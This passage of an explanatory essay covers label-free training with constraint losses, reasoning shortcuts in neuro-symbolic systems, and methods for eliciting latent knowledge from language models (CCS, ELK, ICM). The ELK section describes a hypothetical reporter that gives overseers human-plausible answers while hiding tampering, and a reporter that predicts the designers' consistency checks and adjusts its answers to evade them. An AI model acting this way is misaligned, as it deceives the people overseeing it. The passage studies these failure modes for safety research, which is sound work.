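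A designer who knows that 5% of parts are defective can use that share as the target instead. But the share is 5% only on average. In batches of 16 parts, 44% contain no defective part, and applying the target to each batch would penalise the right answers on all of them. Even an exact target only controls how many parts the network labels defective. Out of 1,000 parts, the network could label 50 sound ones defective, miss all 50 defects and still be 90% accurate.

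VICReg mostly avoids this problem because its coordinates have no fixed scale. A coordinate that is 0 for sound parts and 4.6 for defective ones has a standard deviation of 1, so a rare property can still meet the requirement.

### Excluding swaps and relabellings

Spread and balance terms can't detect a swap between equally common classes, so researchers who study reasoning shortcuts have tried four other remedies.

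One remedy is to let the network use only one part of the input for each concept. This eliminated the shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues found in digit addition and three-bit parity with complete data. For parity, the result depends on whether the bits share a network. If each bit has its own network, four solutions remain: the right one and three that each invert two bits, which leaves the parity unchanged. If all three bits share one network, inverting one bit means inverting all three, which changes the parity, so only the right solution remains.

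This remedy assumes that each concept depends on a separate part of the input and that somebody can isolate that part. Digits in separate images meet this condition automatically. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that street scenes require either hand-drawn boxes around the objects or software that finds them, and that the software makes mistakes.

**Adding tasks.** A second task that uses the same concepts can exclude relabellings that the first one allows. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product or both. They used three systems. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each final answer from the probabilities of the concepts, semantic loss penalises outputs that are unlikely to satisfy the rule, and logic tensor networks (LTN) work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. These are the F1 scores for the digits:

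| Trained to predict | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Product | 37.6% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Both | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

The second task has to resolve the ambiguity that the first one leaves. Suppose the network sees a 4 and a 5. The sum 9 and the product 20 determine the two numbers but not their order, so the network could still swap them unless another pair settles which is which. If the second task is instead to identify the larger digit, the two answers determine the order but not the numbers, since 3 and 6 would fit too. Adding tasks also requires correct final answers for each one, and the concepts must mean the same thing in all of them.

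**Reconstructing the input.** A second network, the decoder, can be trained to reconstruct the input from the concepts the first network outputs. If the first network labels both 2 and 4 as "3", the decoder lacks the information to reproduce the right digit. Reconstruction therefore excludes solutions that merge concepts, but not those that only rename them. It would be enough for MNIST-Half, where both wrong solutions give two digits the same label. It does not exclude the 576 one-to-one solutions for three-bit parity.

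Reconstruction can also fail to stop the network from merging two digits. Handwriting varies, so the decoder also receives numbers that describe the style of the image. The guarantee assumes that these numbers contain no information about which digit it is. If they do, the decoder can still draw the right digit after the network has merged it with another. Photographs of traffic are also difficult to redraw.

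Labelling some concepts excludes false solutions directly, but a few labels may not be enough. According to the formulas of Marconato and colleagues, for three-bit parity with an unrestricted network, labelling two of the four combinations for each parity reduces the number of solutions from 65,536 to 256. If the network must also reconstruct its input, the number falls from 576 to 4. Excluding every false solution requires labels for all eight combinations, or for six with reconstruction. The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept, so 21 concepts have about two million. If the network reads each concept separately, one label can serve for many combinations.

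Marconato and colleagues tested these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, with its 16 training pairs, using networks that already read each digit separately. The table gives their scores on the digits:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy term | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Some digit labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
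| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

No single remedy worked for any of the systems. Reconstruction failed because a system can fit the 16 pairs while giving every digit a different wrong name. The entropy term helped LTN but reduced its score on the sums from 98.1% to 81.9%. Labels and the entropy term together worked well for two systems, while semantic loss did best with labels and reconstruction. Marconato and colleagues conclude that no general recipe exists, which the table supports.

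Results were less dramatic on real driving scenes, where labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but reduced its score on driving actions from 71.4% to 68.2%. Annotators had wrongly marked the relevant concepts as absent in many scenes where the car could turn left, and every version of the system learned to predict that they were absent.

One way to use fewer labels is to store a few labelled examples of each concept and compare new inputs with them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a result by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) that one example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling. The result assumes that the network's internal representations of different concepts form separate clusters.

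### Linking each output to one logical statement

Takemura and Inoue tried to reduce vacuous satisfaction and relabelling by changing how the network connects to the rules. In their system, each output corresponds to one logical atom, a basic statement such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". A matrix encodes which atoms each rule contains. If the outputs break a rule, the training signal goes directly to the outputs for the atoms in that rule.

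The experiments compared this system with a network trained without rules and with six other methods, using 10,000 training examples, five passes through the data and ten runs each. The first task was to learn unlabelled sixes from the upside-down rule. The second was MNIST-Half, first with its original four sums and then with up to three more. The MNIST-Half columns give accuracy on the digits 0 to 4.

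| Method | Upside-down sixes not read as 9 | Sixes recognised | MNIST-Half, 4 sums | 5 sums | 7 sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 33.0% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| LTN | 99.6% | 7.8% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
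| Dual variables | 96.9% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Matrix method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

In the first task, most methods satisfied the rule by no longer reading upside-down sixes as nines. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the sixes, and its accuracy on all ten digits was 96.7%, compared with 88.4% without rules. In a mirrored version of the task, it recognised 65.6% of the nines, which had no labels.

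Takemura and Inoue attribute the success to the one-to-one link, but they acknowledge two results that don't fit this explanation well. NeurASP has the same kind of link but recognised no sixes, and DeepStochLog recognised the most sixes without one. They conclude that the way the system is optimised matters too.

They also write that their encoding forces each atom to be nearly true or nearly false. The formula doesn't require that. Let $x$ be the network's confidence that the upside-down image is a 9 and $y$ its confidence that the upright image is a 6. The rule's violation works out as

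$$\max(0,\; x - y)$$

which is zero when both are 0.5. This formula may explain the result better than the link does. Whenever $x$ is larger than $y$, training lowers $x$ and raises $y$ equally strongly, whereas with the common penalty $x(1-y)$ the push on $y$ fades as $x$ falls.

For MNIST-Half, Takemura and Inoue report digit accuracy but not how often the sums were right, which we can only partly infer. All three readings that fit the original four sums get 0 and 1 right, and those digits make up 41% of the test images of 0 to 4. The 41.1% scores of NeurASP and the matrix method are therefore consistent with networks that got the sums right but misread every 2, 3 and 4.

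The methods that scored 19.1% can't have learned any of the three readings. A network would get the same score by giving every image the same answer, either 0 or 4. Takemura and Inoue say such methods satisfy the constraints with wrong concepts, but on this task the methods probably failed to learn the sums at all. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below what guessing would score and may come from a fault in the set-up.

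The fifth sum, 0+2=2, leaves only the correct reading. NeurASP then reached 97.4%, while the matrix method reached 68.3% and needed two more sums to get close to 100%. So the one-to-one link adds no information about what the images mean, and it does not guarantee that training finds the correct reading even when the rules allow no other.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the rules Takemura and Inoue print for their own method allow only one pair of digits for each sum, so a total of 5 would require a 2 followed by a 3. This amounts to labelling both images. The printed rules for NeurASP also allow 3+2 and 4+1. Takemura and Inoue say that their printed rules are only illustrative and that all methods had the same information. The 41.1% score supports this, since a network trained with labels should have scored much higher.

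They also tested sums where only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. With 25,600 examples and division by 9, DeepProbLog read 89.5% of digits correctly and the matrix method 63.5%. With division by 10, no method exceeded 17.8%, probably partly because dividing by 10 allows a new false solution. Adding 5 to both digits adds 10 to their sum, so a network that reads every digit as 5 higher, wrapping from 9 to 0, always gets the remainder right.

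### Learning the rule from simulated outputs

For rules that are too complicated to write down, Ren and colleagues used examples of valid outputs from a simulator, a method they call adversarial constraint learning. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish simulated outputs from those of the main network, and trained the main network to produce outputs that the discriminator can't tell from simulated ones. The simulator produces only outputs, so nobody has to match them with images.

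The first test used 170 frames of a swinging pendulum. The simulator generated regular swings of a fixed size, each lasting 10 to 14 frames, and the discriminator compared five consecutive outputs at a time. The main network received one frame at a time, so it couldn't memorise a valid swing and repeat it. Its outputs had a 96.3% correlation with the pendulum's true position on held-out frames, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on a hand-written rule.

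The second test tracked the hips, knees and feet of people doing a jump and side-kick. Without labels, the network found the right shape of the legs but placed it slightly to one side, because the discriminator scored the shifted positions as equally valid. It located 58% to 73% of positions accurately enough, depending on the joint. Adding labels for one of the 28 training sequences corrected the shift and raised this to 74% to 85%. A network trained on that labelled sequence alone reached 44% to 57%.

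In theory, a perfect discriminator makes the main network's outputs match the whole distribution of valid outputs. This condition is much stronger than a single written rule, and it automatically excludes constant outputs. It still isn't sufficient if some relabelling leaves the distribution unchanged. For example, the mirror image of a valid pendulum swing is also valid, so if the simulated swings start at random points, a network that always swaps left and right produces exactly the right distribution. Ren and colleagues don't discuss this wrong solution.

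The method also assumes that the simulator produces each kind of output as often as it occurs in the data. Suppose half of the simulated kicks go to the left but only 30% of the real ones do. To match the simulator's frequencies, the network would have to report the wrong side for at least a fifth of all kicks. This is the same balance problem, but with the wrong frequencies hidden in the simulator.

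### Are sufficiency terms labels in disguise?

A sceptic could say that all these methods bring the labels back in another form. The walking-man loss was written with the knowledge that the man moves, and the Peach and Mario loss includes a guess about how often each combination occurs. Ren and colleagues watched the pendulum video to find out how long a swing takes, then wrote the simulator.

Stewart and Ermon largely accept this. They call designing the loss "a form of supervision" and say it can take a lot of time. They reply that this time doesn't grow with the amount of data and that the same loss often works on new data without changes.

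The reply is right about large datasets, since labelling a million images at ten seconds each would take nearly 2,800 hours. It is less convincing for the paper's own experiments. At that speed, one person could label all 507 walking-man images in about 85 minutes, probably less time than it took to find terms and weights that worked.

Das and Chaudhari report that LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-100 varied by up to 7.7 points with the weight of its anti-collapse term, and that new data may require a new search for the best weight. Choosing the weight by comparing accuracy requires labels. Balestriero and LeCun found that LeJEPA's training loss closely tracks its accuracy and can help people choose between models, which partly removes the need for labels.

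An assumption can also fail on new data without anyone noticing. A balance term that worked on equally common classes would favour wrong answers on the factory parts, and the loss would not show it. Checking for this takes a small number of labels. If a network is wrong on 5% of cases, a random sample of 100 labelled cases will include at least one error more than 99% of the time, whether the dataset has ten thousand cases or ten million. The amount of labelling then grows with the number of datasets rather than their size, provided that somebody can label those 100 cases reliably.

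## Does logical consistency single out what a language model knows?

Logical consistency does not single out what a language model knows, because many other properties of a text are just as consistent. Anyone can check a label-free network that locates a pillow in a video by looking at the video, but a language model may give answers that nobody can check. Researchers can still require those answers to obey logic, for example that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned that requirement into a constraint loss in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

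### Looking inside the model

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it may repeat a common misconception even if it has the information to correct it. Companies then train models further on human ratings, which rewards answers that look right to the raters. Where people can't judge the answer, labels also reflect what looks right to them.

Burns and colleagues therefore used the model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text, and the researchers hoped that some combination of them would indicate whether the text is true. "Knowledge" here means only information of this kind, so the method doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs the way a person does.

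Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with unanswered yes-or-no questions. It turns each question $q_i$ into a contrast pair, such as $x_i^+$ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x_i^-$ = "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, but nobody has to say which. The language model processes both texts, and the method records the activations $\phi(x)$ at the end of each. Training leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a probe, a very small classifier that takes the activations as input.

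The most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then turns the result $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a number, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The subtraction rules out a probe that answers "Yes" to everything, because it gives the score $\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b$ the same average over the "Yes" texts as over the "No" texts. The score therefore can't be high for all of one group and low for all of the other.

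This step works best if "Yes" and "No" are equally often right. Suppose one activation is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. With balanced answers, its averages over the "Yes" texts and over the "No" texts are both zero, so subtracting them changes nothing. If "Yes" is right 95% of the time, the averages are 0.9 and −0.9. After subtraction, most texts are at 0.1 or −0.1, where a little noise could hide the difference between true and false. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which requires labels.

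### The loss and its constant solution

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

$$\big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2$$

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has no consistency loss, so Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which is zero only if at least one of the two probabilities is zero:

$$\min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

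This is a sufficiency term, like the reward for spread that Stewart and Ermon used for the walking man. It would not work alone either, because a probe could output 0 for every text. For single pairs, the losses are:

| Probability for "Yes" text | Probability for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
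| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best constant output is 0.4, which still has a loss of 0.20, so a confident probe always does better. After training, the method averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and sorts the questions into two groups by whether the average is above 0.5.

### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage, with about nine wordings for each. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The table compares CCS with calibrated prompting and with a classifier trained with labels on the same kind of activations (last column). Calibrated prompting takes the model's own answers and adjusts the threshold so that both answers are equally common.

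| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS closes about a quarter of the gap between prompting and using labels, and nearly two thirds of its average gain comes from T5. Its results also vary less with the wording of the question, typically by 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for prompting.

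The more interesting results come from tests where the model's own answers were poor. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They acknowledge that a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model rather than misled it. They also tested DeBERTa on product reviews in a format where its outputs should carry little information. Those outputs were 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7%.

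Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. So the activations contain something that correlates with right answers on quite different tasks, and CCS can often find it without labels.

### Which group is true?

The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups contains the true statements. Replacing every probability $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the consistency loss unchanged, and a fully confident probe stays fully confident. Chen and Zhang had the same problem when half their runs produced the rock-strength curve upside down.

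Burns and colleagues scored each test set with the probe's answers as given and with them reversed, then kept the higher accuracy. This uses the labels to decide, once per test set, whether to reverse the answers. It also means no probe can score below 50%. On 400 test questions, random guessing would average about 52%, and a probe that was right 40% of the time would score 60%.

Their appendix proposes a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Spain" in the other. If the groups separate true from false, exactly one of these statements is true, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The group to which the probe assigns the "and" sentence is therefore the false one. Negation can't identify the false group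 because its rule stays the same when true and false are swapped, whereas swapping them turns "and" into "or".

Burns and colleagues say that this works in principle if the model can handle conjunctions. It also requires that the two groups already separate true from false, and that the probe work on compound sentences as well as simple ones. The normalisation could spoil the test too, because every conjunction of this kind is false, and subtracting the average activations of a set of them would remove the information that the test needs.

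The test is also limited because it would work equally well for somebody else's beliefs. If the probe had detected what a character called Alice believes, the conjunction would correctly show which statements Alice accepts, but not that these were Alice's beliefs rather than the model's knowledge.

### Any property of the questions gives a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss permits far more than a flip. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Define a probe by

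$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Substituting these values into the two losses gives

$$\big[\,h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\,\big]^2 = \big[\,h(q_i) - h(q_i)\,\big]^2 = 0$$

$$\min\{\,h(q_i),\; 1 - h(q_i)\,\}^2 = 0$$

The second loss is zero because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ is always 0. The probe's final answer is the average of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - (1 - h(q_i))$, which is $h(q_i)$. So this probe has a perfect score even though its answers show only whether the question has an even number of words. A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but it can get as close as we like.

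The proof works because the loss never compares one question with another. The probe can label either text in each pair as true, so the loss has $2^n$ perfect solutions for $n$ different questions, or more than a million for twenty. The Peach and Mario rule left six relabellings however many images there were, whereas here each new question doubles the number of solutions. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem that unlabelled data can't identify the factors behind an image. Later methods, such as internal coherence maximization, compare answers to different questions.

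Their second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. For any probe and any property, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers follow that property. We get it with an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Wherever exactly one of "the probe answers Yes" and "the question has the property" is true, we replace both probabilities with one minus their value. In this example, the property is that the question contains a number:

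| Question | Original probabilities (Yes text, No text) | Original answer | Contains a number? | Change? | New probabilities | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | no | yes | 0.1, 0.8 | No |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0.2, 0.7 | No | no | no | 0.2, 0.7 | No |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 0.8, 0.1 | Yes | yes | no | 0.8, 0.1 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.1, 0.9 | No | yes | yes | 0.9, 0.1 | Yes |

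The original probe is right on all four questions, and the new one is wrong on two. Both have a total loss of 0.10, calculated with a slightly corrected confidence loss. The original confidence loss is low only when at least one probability is near 0, which is why a constant 0.4 has a lower loss than a constant 0.5. The corrected version squares the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, so it treats 0 and 1 alike.

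### Why does it work at all?

The theorems show that these false probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues say that training may not find them. A probe that computes a weighted sum of activations can't represent every property of the questions. For example, if the activations don't encode whether a question has an even number of words, the probe probably can't learn to predict that for new questions. CCS did much better than chance, so something other than the loss must lead it to right answers.

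Burns and colleagues' own results suggest that it is salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out in the activations. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied it to the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ and split the results at zero. This reached 70.1% accuracy on average, nearly as good as the 71.2% of CCS. They also found that CCS could sometimes do well when trained on only one contrast pair. They concluded that truth is often a salient feature.

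Farquhar and colleagues are more critical. In their tests, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Since they regard PCA as ignoring consistency entirely, they suspect that the consistency loss contributes little.

This is slightly unfair to PCA. EleutherAI, a research group that tried to improve on CCS in 2023, pointed out that PCA on contrast pairs already rewards consistency. Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, $s_a$ and $s_b$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them. The variance of the difference $a - b$ is then

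$$s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2\,r\,s_a s_b$$

PCA finds the direction that maximizes this variance. The scores must vary a lot, which resembles confidence, and $b$ should be low when $a$ is high, which resembles negation consistency. Much of the logical structure therefore comes from the contrast pairs, and either method finds whichever property differs most clearly within them.

EleutherAI also required paraphrases to get similar scores, and optionally used some labels. It evaluated the probes on the Quirky Models benchmark, whose models make systematic errors whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. It trained the probes on easy questions in prompts where the model was truthful, and tested them on harder questions in prompts where it was not. It then measured the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

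Averaged over all layers of the models, the scores were 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs, 0.63 for a simple method that used only labels, and 0.648 for the best combination. Rewarding variance helped, but the term for negation consistency made the results worse. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

### Planting a more prominent feature

If CCS finds whatever is most prominent, adding something more prominent than the right answer should mislead it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starts.

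In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. For Chinchilla, the label-free methods classified the reviews accurately with the normal texts, but accuracy fell to chance, 50%, with the added words. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. Results varied among the 50 CCS probes, but a substantial number separated the two words perfectly.

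Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so the probe can't tell them apart by that word alone. It needs a direction that depends on the combination of words, such as one that is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. Chinchilla's activations evidently contained such a direction, which is surprising because it had no obvious use.

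The second experiment was more realistic. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the effect was clear.

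In the third experiment, the prompt's worked examples showed an anti-capitalist Alice who answered correctly except when a text was about a company. The prompt did not give her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla still gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while getting most other topics right. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic, and the instruction-trained T5 was unaffected.

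These experiments are a little harsh. Telling the model that everybody copies Alice makes her opinion an excellent guide to the next word, and few real datasets contain random opinions of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one before it, rather than Alice's opinion as such.

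The prompt also mattered when no feature had been planted. On questions designed to exploit common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. Those instructions don't change which answers are true, and without labels nobody would know which prompt to trust.

Later work supports the view that a feature's prominence determines whether these methods find it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that datasets whose pairs fail to isolate exactly one feature can explain why CCS's performance varies so much. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that very prominent features unrelated to truth lowered the accuracy of every method it tested.

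### How many features behave like truth?

Defenders of the approach can accept all this and still hope to repair it by adding logical tests. "Banana" and "Shed" mislead a probe, but they would fail almost any further test. Burns has argued that only a few features in a model will consistently behave like truth. A model might represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so. It would be unlikely to represent one particular celebrity's opinion on every question unless the prompt called for it. If so, researchers could find all the truth-like features and use further checks to choose between them.

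Farquhar and colleagues dispute the number of consistent sets of beliefs that a model represents. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so further consistency checks may not rule them out. Both positions are predictions about what models contain and aren't based on counts.

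The exact number of labels may matter less than getting the right ones. If each label halved the list of candidates, ten would be enough to choose among a thousand. But a label can separate truth from popular opinion only on a question where popular opinion is wrong, and there the labellers are likely to share the mistake. The evidence for CCS can't separate the two either, because Burns and colleagues tested it on questions that people can answer. On those questions, a probe for what people believe would do about as well as a probe for the truth.

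### A reporter that says what people would believe

The hardest rival to rule out comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must contain information about the tampering.

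To get at that information, the designers train a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They have reliable labels only for situations that people understand. At least two reporters fit those labels perfectly:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor's computations imply a theft, it reports that the diamond is gone.
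- The human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that the diamond is safe.

The human simulator passes the negation, conjunction and paraphrase checks described so far because it copies the beliefs of a sensible person. Such a person who believes that the diamond is in the vault also denies that it is gone. They reject a conjunction if one half seems false, and give the same answer when somebody rephrases the question. The conjunction test would also identify the simulator's "true" group correctly. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does.

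Burns suggested separating what the model knows from what a person would believe by using questions that are too hard for people. A person who doesn't know the answer should give it a probability near 50%, while a model that knows it should be confident. The confidence loss in CCS already penalizes uncertainty, with a loss of 0.25 when both texts have a probability of 0.5. But this doesn't help when people are confidently wrong, as they would be about a well-made fake diamond.

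A bad reporter can also pass a consistency check. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one that picks a world at random from those a person would consider possible, then answers as if it were real. If a person thinks the diamond is equally likely to be real or fake, this reporter says "real" with certainty for some videos and "fake" with certainty for others. Its answers about any one video are confident and consistent with each other.

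### Comparing answers across situations

Christiano and colleagues found a check that the simple human simulator fails. Suppose some harmless-looking action X often helps a thief tamper with the camera, and people don't know this. Given X, the true chance of tampering is 49% and, independently, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe in about 50% of cases. People think both chances are 1%.

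The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as we would expect from independent events. The diamond looks safe in half of the cases, and the human simulator assigns equal probability to tampering and a safe diamond as explanations. It therefore reports each in about 25% of cases. It almost never reports both, because either explanation makes the other unnecessary, whereas independent events would occur together in about 6% of cases. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so the pattern only appears when somebody compares the answers for many inputs.

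A penalty for such patterns would favour the direct translator over the simple human simulator. But a more elaborate reporter could start from human beliefs, predict which patterns the designers will look for, and adjust its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists. Otherwise, consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, whereas in practice people also rely on inductive biases, such as a preference for simple theories, to choose between consistent stories. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight, and think that some consistency check might make honest reporting the easier strategy to compute.

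"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers preferring the simpler reporter. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to translate the predictor's concepts into ours. This favors the direct translator if the predictor uses concepts similar to ours. If the predictor works with something like individual atoms, the translation could be more complex than the model of a person.

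Simulating human opinion may take a language model almost no extra computation. It is trained to predict what people write, so its activations may already include what people would say about a statement. A probe could then extract human opinion as easily as the truth.

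## Can coherence across many answers take the place of labels?

Coherence across many answers can take the place of labels if the model already understands the concept and nothing else in the data stands out more. Contrast-consistent search compared only the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question, so every new question doubled the number of perfect solutions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which instead measures how well each answer fits the answers to all the other questions.

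### Scoring a set of labels

ICM starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text, and a list of claims to label True or False. A typical claim is "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The method hides one label, puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for each label in turn and adds up the logarithms:

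$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled claims, and $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$. This sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. It is close to zero if the model can infer every label from the rest, which should happen when all the labels follow a single concept that the model knows. The full score subtracts $I(D)$, the number of contradictions between labels:

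$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is usually 50. Since $n$ claims have $2^n$ possible sets of labels, ICM can't try them all. It searches in a way similar to simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result in order to escape from early mistakes:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds more likely, given the current labels.
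3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
5. Return to step 2, which may also pick a claim that already has a label.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls slowly, so the search becomes more selective. The search also tends to label easy claims first. If we ignore the effect on other labels, adding a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3, and at the starting temperature the search keeps it 59% of the time, compared with only 3% for a label with a probability of 0.5.

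### Giving every claim the same label

Mutual predictability alone favours giving every claim the same label. Suppose there are 100 claims, consisting of 50 comparisons each written in both orders. If every label is True, a model that sees 99 of them will predict True for the remaining claim, whatever its content. If it gives each label a probability of 0.99, the natural log probabilities sum to −1.0. The correct set of labels scores lower, at −22.3, if the model gives each one a probability of 0.8.

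The rule that "A beats B" contradicts "B beats A" excludes the constant solution, but the score's penalty for contradictions is too small to do this by itself. In this example, the constant labels gain 1,065 points from predictability and lose at most 100 for contradictions. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that maximising the score still left many contradictions. Step 3 is the main reason the constant solution is excluded, because it forces the two versions of a comparison to have opposite labels.

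Without the logical rule, the search almost always collapsed on Alpaca, a collection of paired replies to users' requests, but rarely on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For TruthfulQA and for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the stated rule is that two different answers can't both be true. Labelling every answer False satisfies this rule, so the only constant solution it excludes is labelling every answer True.

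### Inverting every label

Reversing all the labels on a set of comparisons breaks no rule, because each pair still has one True and one False. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims:

| Claim | Right labels | Inverted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True |
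| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False |

They say that the right set scores higher because the model has already learned the meaning of "harmless" and so gives True a high probability for the second and fourth claims. If a meaningless word replaced "harmless", the two columns would be equally coherent.

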